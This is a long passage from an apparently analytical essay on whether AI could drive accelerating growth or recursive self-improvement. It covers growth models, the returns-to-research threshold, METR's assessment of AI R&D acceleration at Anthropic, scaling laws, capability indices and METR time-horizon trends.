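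David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted one smooth curve instead, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 40 years, at which point the curve goes to infinity. Roodman's central estimate for when the curve fitted in his paper goes to infinity was 2047. Karnofsky interprets the infinity to mean that growth would become as fast as physical limits allow.

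People still dispute whether Roodman chose the right shape of curve. It fits recent generations badly because it predicts accelerating growth, while world growth has stayed at a few percent a year. Growth theorists have a common explanation for both the earlier acceleration and the recent steady growth. For most of history, a richer world fed more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer again. This loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. If this explanation is right, growth could accelerate again once something other than population growth turns output into more thinkers.

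### When money can buy labour

In the textbook model, output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Savings add to capital but not to labour. If a country doubles its machines while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Each round of investment raises output by less than the last, and in the long run the economy grows only as fast as technology and population allow.

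Now suppose that AI can do everything workers do. The computers that run it are capital, so savings can add to both inputs, and doubling them doubles output. The simplest version is

Y = A × K

If people invest a share s of output and nothing wears out, the economy grows at the rate s × A, where A is the yearly output per dollar of capital. When each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year and people invest a quarter of that, growth stays at 10% a year for as long as the assumptions hold. Better technology raises A, which permanently raises the growth rate. Doubling A takes growth from 10% to 20%. Since AI can also do research, the economy can spend some of its output on raising A.

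Two reviews assess this argument. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) found that many standard models produce explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, if AI can replace human labour. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), also considered this plausible under the same condition, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted because nobody knew how governments would respond, how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth or how quickly automation would proceed. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates far lower growth, but he assumes that AI will take over only a limited set of tasks within ten years.

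*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for accelerating growth. It describes each causal link by its elasticity, the percentage by which the result changes when the input changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the loop's strength. One such loop is financial: more computation and data make a better model, which earns more, which pays for more computation and data. If 1% more computation and data raises income by more than 1%, this loop is enough to make growth accelerate. It can operate in a single company or a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think it already operates in AI companies, though investors still supply most of the money those companies spend. They expect the economy-wide loop to be slower.

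### The loop through software

Research on algorithms could speed up without new chips. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes Davidson's scenario, which begins with AI that does research as well as a top human scientist. He thinks fewer than a hundred people may drive today's biggest innovations, while a company could run thousands or millions of copies of such a system. Better algorithms would let the same chips do more research, which would produce still better algorithms. Estimates from interviews with AI researchers put the resulting speedup between twofold and twentyfold, and Davidson has suggested that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a year.

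Against this, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. In a simple form of a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that Cunningham and colleagues build on,

growth rate of A = R ÷ A^b

The larger b is, the more each discovery adds to the difficulty of the next. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows as A rises. If AI does all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers, R grows in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−b). The growth rate rises if b is below 1 and falls if b is above 1.

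Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), express the same threshold in terms of the return to research, r. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles, and it equals 1/b in the model above. The loop sustains itself if r is greater than 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

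| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 29 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten, a thousandfold gain | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |

In the last column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. Something would stop the growth before then, but the formula doesn't show at what point.

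Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady progress takes more and more researchers. This is strong evidence that b is above zero, so a fixed human workforce will not produce an explosion. The studies don't settle whether b is below 1, which is what matters when the research workforce grows with its own discoveries. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, the borderline value, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort devoted to improving it have both roughly tripled each year. The data are far too poor to distinguish an r of 0.8 from one of 1.25.

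### Work that does not speed up

In the model so far, AI does all the research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that, as in Amdahl's law, even a few tasks that machines cannot do can limit a whole economy's growth if its tasks depend on one another.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI training needs two processes that at first use the same amount of computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computation from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. No further improvement to that process can make training more than twice as efficient. They call this a growth spurt, because progress looks like the start of an explosion until the easy improvements run out. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily,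 such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more work to test.

Predicting which tasks will resist automation is hard. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may not soon be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitized scientific papers. But it adds that designing algorithms also seemed a fairly safe job until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

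In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were about to set off accelerating growth, early signs such as faster productivity growth should already appear in economic statistics. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His results are good evidence about the economy he studied, but his tests could easily miss a feedback loop that began inside a few companies, and his data predate the AI systems that now do research.

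The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the growth assumptions in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Besides citing bottlenecks, physical limits and the rising difficulty of finding ideas, he argued that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Measurements of AI show something similar. The figures in Cunningham and colleagues imply that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of Ho and colleagues' work on combining many tests into one scale. But the feedback loop would remain strong if every 4.5 points also doubled the amount of research the AI could do, so Thorstad's argument also depends on extra points increasing research by less than that.

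Computing power is the most concrete of the limits. Researchers test ideas by training models, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI scientists sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computation, but their findings were inconclusive.

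Gundlach and colleagues found that the main innovations help more in larger training runs, which adds a second limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more hardware. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones, and could look for other methods if the spending stopped.

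The loop could also accelerate without changing much outside the laboratory, because it requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. A system could improve quickly at those while making ordinary progress in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the opposite view, that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated. Reed describes that view as almost the default story in the industry.

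### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested their condition in September 2026 with public data. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each additional index point raises a company's research effort by about 15%, enough to double it over 4.5 points. To estimate the actual increase, they started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Quadrupling over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be to sustain itself.

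They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But they also expect each point to be worth more as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result depends on how quickly algorithms improve, the same uncertain number that skewed Cotra's forecast. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If research effort still triples annually, the other estimates they list change the threshold as follows.

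| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the assumption used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (Ho) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under Ho's best guess, a return of 9% is above the threshold, so the conclusion reverses. The break-even point is about sevenfold a year. The productivity figure matters as much. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those replace the fourfold gain, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

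The futurist Ramez Naam was similarly sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month. He calculated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress, and warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

Anthropic announced in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This index measures who leads the work, and it could rise without projects finishing any sooner. Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Anthropic said in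 its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point.

Anthropic then invited METR to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and in November published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

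That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Some of the acceleration is also visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

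METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. This is close enough to Anthropic's threshold that people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks it probably has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts that shortly before METR's study appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

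Sceptics quoted there object that Anthropic's spending on computation has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but training is only one use of chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, part of what METR credits to AI also came from buying many more chips to run it on. That share can't keep growing at such a rate, because it can't exceed 100%.

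The most striking and least reliable figure comes from employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model, who said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling is accurate and the two models were less than about 4.5 index points apart, the loop would be above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Researchers' time is also only one input to research, so total output rises by less than their productivity does.

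Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

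The pace can double whether r is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and no leading laboratory has stopped adding those. Until one does, examining the bottlenecks is the best way to predict what happens next. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

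## Trend lines fitted to AI performance

To judge whether AI research was speeding up, METR and Cunningham et al. needed a measure of how capable each model is. Forecasters can also extend such a measure into the future without estimating the brain's computing power or the returns to research. Of these measures, a language model's prediction error follows the most regular trend.

### Scaling laws

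A language model trains by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. The scaling laws that Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published in 2020 are power laws. For computation, the simplest form is

loss = a × C^(−α)

where C is the training computation and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so researchers can train several small models, draw the line and read off the loss of a far larger one.

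The 2020 fits implied that a developer with more computation should use most of it for bigger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should instead grow at the same rate. A smaller model that they trained on more data beat a much larger one trained with about the same computation. The loss still followed a power law, but the original line had described only one way of training, and a better way gave a lower line. The following year, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used a tiny fraction of the computation, an impressive success for a method that people often call naive.

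However, OpenAI had predicted an average. In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei called the loss "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, but said that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". While he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, nobody could tell when models would learn arithmetic or programming, and some abilities appeared abruptly. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. Progress can be gradual even when an ability appears abruptly, since the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer to a sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets the sum right. But a forecaster would have to know in advance which probabilities to track.

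Amodei also had no satisfying explanation for why scaling works, and called it "almost entirely an empirical fact". He had noticed the pattern in speech recognition systems, when he added layers and trained for longer, and then saw it again in games and robotics. He thought it very unlikely that the scaling laws would stop. If they did fail, he said, his explanation would be that a few rare words matter most for a skill such as advanced programming but contribute little to the average loss over all text. The loss could then keep falling as predicted while the skill stopped improving.

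The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the more general objection that nobody knows which height on a trend line corresponds to which event. Its page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. People can extrapolate perplexity, a number calculated from the loss, but they have to run the AI to find out what perplexity goes with a given standard of chess.

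This is a strong objection to any forecast that infers consequences directly from loss, such as the one in Amodei's June 2026 essay. Even so, OpenAI has published the perplexity (a measure of loss) of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress, as Zvi reports in *AI #197*. The objection is weaker if the chart directly tracks the ability that people care about, which is why most forecasters have moved from loss to tests.

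### Test scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, usually with a score between 0% and 100%. These limits make scores hard to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues describe the relation between a model's capability C and its score on a benchmark of difficulty D with a sigmoid:

score = σ(s × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The constant s sets how steeply scores rise, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose that s is 1 and that capability starts four units below the difficulty and rises by a steady one unit a year. The yearly scores are then 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first three scores would predict 50% almost ten years after the start, but the model reaches it after four. A line through the middle three reaches 100% about a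 year after the last of them, although scores are by then rising much more slowly.

A benchmark is saturated at the top of the curve, where better models no longer get noticeably higher scores. This now tends to happen within a few years or even months. Designers also often pick questions that the best current models get wrong, so a new benchmark starts near the bottom of the curve, where scores show almost no trend. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has written tests hard enough to challenge them.

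Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating all the capabilities and difficulties together, from 1,324 scores. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, by using other models that took both tests. The scale has no natural zero, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

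Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while scores on OpenAI's internal version have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

A single number leaves things out. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which suggests that companies train for different strengths. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but two issues later he judged that Astra "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". That is one user's opinion, but the index isn't designed to detect such a loss. METR used Anthropic's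 version of the index in the November study. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that it covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement.

It is also hard to say how much better a model is when it scores ten points higher. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that people can't determine whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI.

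Ho and colleagues' own results illustrate the difficulty. They found that capability on their scale predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to a time horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 converts to about 3 hours. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so the same progress is linear in the score and exponential in the time horizon. A forecaster can extend either line and get the same date for any given level of performance, but whether the progress is exponential depends as much on the unit as on the technology.

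### METR's time horizon

An advantage of measuring AI performance in minutes is that people understand the unit. METR's chart of time horizons has become the most cited trend line in the field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software scores each attempt. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a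 program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

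p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. In an invented example, h is 60 minutes, the logarithms are base 2 and β is 0.6.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
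| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

An AI with a time horizon of one hour therefore fails at some short tasks and completes a few that would take a person all day. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, which may be much less or much more than an hour.

The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the dates when companies released the models:

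log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 ÷ b. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check using only the two ends of the line, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 6.3 months. This rate is slightly faster than the fitted one because o3 lies above the line.

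The same calculation can forecast when AI will reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours. That is about 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it would take 6.5 more doublings. At 207 days each, AI would get there around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues allowed for more uncertainty and gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

### Half the time and most of the time

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so Kwa and colleagues also calculated the horizon for 80% success. It was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

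*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether an AI has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task. If it did, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap between the two horizons is wider. Some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length, so a model can succeed at an 8-hour task and fail at one that takes 20 minutes.

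The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons has grown in more recent models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% reliability and about one hour for 80%, a fourteenfold difference. Reliable performance may therefore not follow the 50% trend after a fixed delay. Kwa and colleagues considered their set of tasks too small to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

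### How fast does the horizon double?

The seven-month doubling time is an average over six years, and the rate differs over shorter periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. He had thought a much faster jump was possible, to a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but it did not happen.

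In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks that included 31 of 8 hours or more, up from 14, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. In November METR published another update with even longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

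| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2024 (Kwa and colleagues) | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| 2025 to August (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks (METR) | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks (METR) | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 10 times |

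Two estimates for 2024 differ by six weeks, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall direction is clearer. Extending the original line from o3 gives a horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The actual horizon was about 40 hours, a working week, so in a year and a half the best-known trend line in AI had underestimated progress by a factor of about four.

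Kwa and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found a doubling time of only about 70 days. The benchmark's time labels may partly explain this, because they are for an engineer who already knows the code. If outsiders take much longer on the easier problems than the labeled times, the labels understate early models' horizons and make the growth look too steep.

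The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. On METR's internal software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A "one-hour task" is one that takes an hour for a skilled person new to the project, though an employee who knows the project may need only a few minutes.

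In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested whether such problems affect the trend by recalculating it with allowance for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that raises all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its most capable people, which would change the slope.

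METR's own correction of a modelling error in March 2026 had a similarly modest effect, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, growth offsets a 20% reduction in less than six weeks.

### Why did the line get steeper?

The horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than they did before. Many people attribute this to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and developers reward the attempts that succeed. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. If they are right, AI really did start to improve faster.

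In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, who works at METR and contributed to the original paper, is sceptical and suspects three other causes.

- Both METR and the companies need tasks that a computer can check cheaply, so the tasks on which METR measures AI increasingly resemble the ones on which companies train it. The progress is real but covers a narrower and narrower range of work.
- Some of the longest tasks favour AI. In several, the system can check its score as often as it likes while it works.
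- The break may be luck. With about 20 useful data points, it is hard to distinguish a change of slope from noise, though Becker says this becomes less plausible as more points come in.

His first explanation is the most worrying for forecasters because it would not show up in any of the statistical checks. The line would stay straight and the confidence interval narrow while the horizon gradually stopped representing work in general. It would also affect the ECI, which sped up at about the same time. The benchmarks behind the ECI mostly have checkable answers too, so the agreement between the two trends is weaker confirmation than it looks.

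If reinforcement learning did cause the break, Becker would believe that training on huge amounts of text improves a model at nearly everything, perhaps with a doubling every six months. Reinforcement learning would add to that progress in whatever fields companies choose to pay for, which so far have been software and AI research. On this view, a forecast for some other profession should use the slower rate until companies start using reinforcement learning to train models for it.

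### What is a doubling worth?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They wrote the log-odds of success as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = A − β × f(log t)

where A is the ability of the AI system and f converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as it never went down.

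The curve they found is close to straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

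Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was an artefact by fitting the curve to four-fifths of the task families, predicting the results on the rest, and repeating this for each fifth. Their method was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods nearly agree for the most capable systems, so the reanalysis barely changes the recent end of the chart. They say they do not dispute the exponential growth.

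The flat stretch seems unlikely to explain the break in 2024, although models were passing through it then. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities A on their own, and the rescaled values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so the faster progress since 2024 appears in the abilities too. They conclude that METR's method may in effect estimate a general ability on these tasks and only express it in minutes.

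Their result matters most for forecasts about longer tasks. Few of METR's tasks were longer than a day when they did the analysis, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If month-long tasks turn out to be little harder than week-long ones, horizons will jump without much improvement in AI. If they are far harder, perhaps because they require skills that shorter tasks don't, the horizon could stall even while models improve at the usual rate. Extrapolating to tasks of months or years therefore depends on an assumption about how difficulty rises with length, which nobody can test until such tasks are built.

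### Running out of tasks

METR has had trouble building tasks fast enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the revised set of tasks "nearly saturated" a month after the set was released. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above that level as unreliable. People who fit their own lines to the data have to decide whether to include such models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects when AI will reach a working week, month and year, follows METR's rule and leaves them out. Its line therefore rests on older models, although the newest ones would be the most informative about whether the trend is changing.

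The time horizon was meant to avoid saturation, and in one sense it did, because METR can add harder tasks without starting a new scale. But each addition is expensive, because timing several people on a week-long task takes several weeks of skilled work, and some of them will fail the task. The full title of METR's account of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

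The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Same slope, different level

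To reason about such weaknesses, Becker starts by assuming that AI improves at a similar rate in every field, with its horizon doubling every three to seven months, even where its present level is very low. He doesn't think this is literally true, only a helpful starting point. If it is roughly right, AI's weak fields will reach the present level of its best field after a delay. A field in which the horizon is 16 times shorter is four doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it will reach the best field's present level in 16 months. If the rates of improvement differ, however, the gap between fields could keep growing.

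His main evidence is a METR study by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, who compared time horizons in several fields. Models were much worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at programming, but the horizons rose at strikingly similar rates. Nguyen and Fithian note that, in the same study, the time a person needed was a poor guide to AI success on tasks that involved understanding video, and that another team found the same for a wide range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time doesn't predict AI success, a time horizon and the slope of its trend line have little meaning.

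OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own, which allow a rough test on real work.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through each month's two points, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, which is within Becker's range. The October horizon is shorter than the working week on METR's chart by a factor of nearly 20. So at 50% success, "same slope, different level" describes these figures quite well.

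At 80% success, however, the same curves show hardly any growth, with horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, and he concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie well outside its range. If the October success rate for the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the October horizon would be 26 minutes, double the March figure. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks, progress was faster than these figures suggest.

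The kind of task mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences, much as the loss averages over words, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when AI will be able to do any particular part of the job.

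## When exponential trends end

METR's record of AI performance starts in 2019, so it is too short to show how often trends like this one break. Many older technologies have longer records, which researchers have used to test extrapolation. In an out-of-sample test, they hide the later part of a series, fit a curve to the earlier part and compare the curve's continuation with the hidden data.

### Tests on other technologies

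Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas from the literature. The two best known are

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−a × t)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

where t is time, x is the number of units produced to date, and B, a and w are constants fitted to each technology. Under Moore's law, which originally concerned transistors, costs fall with the calendar. Under Wright's law they fall with experience, so an industry that stops producing also stops improving.

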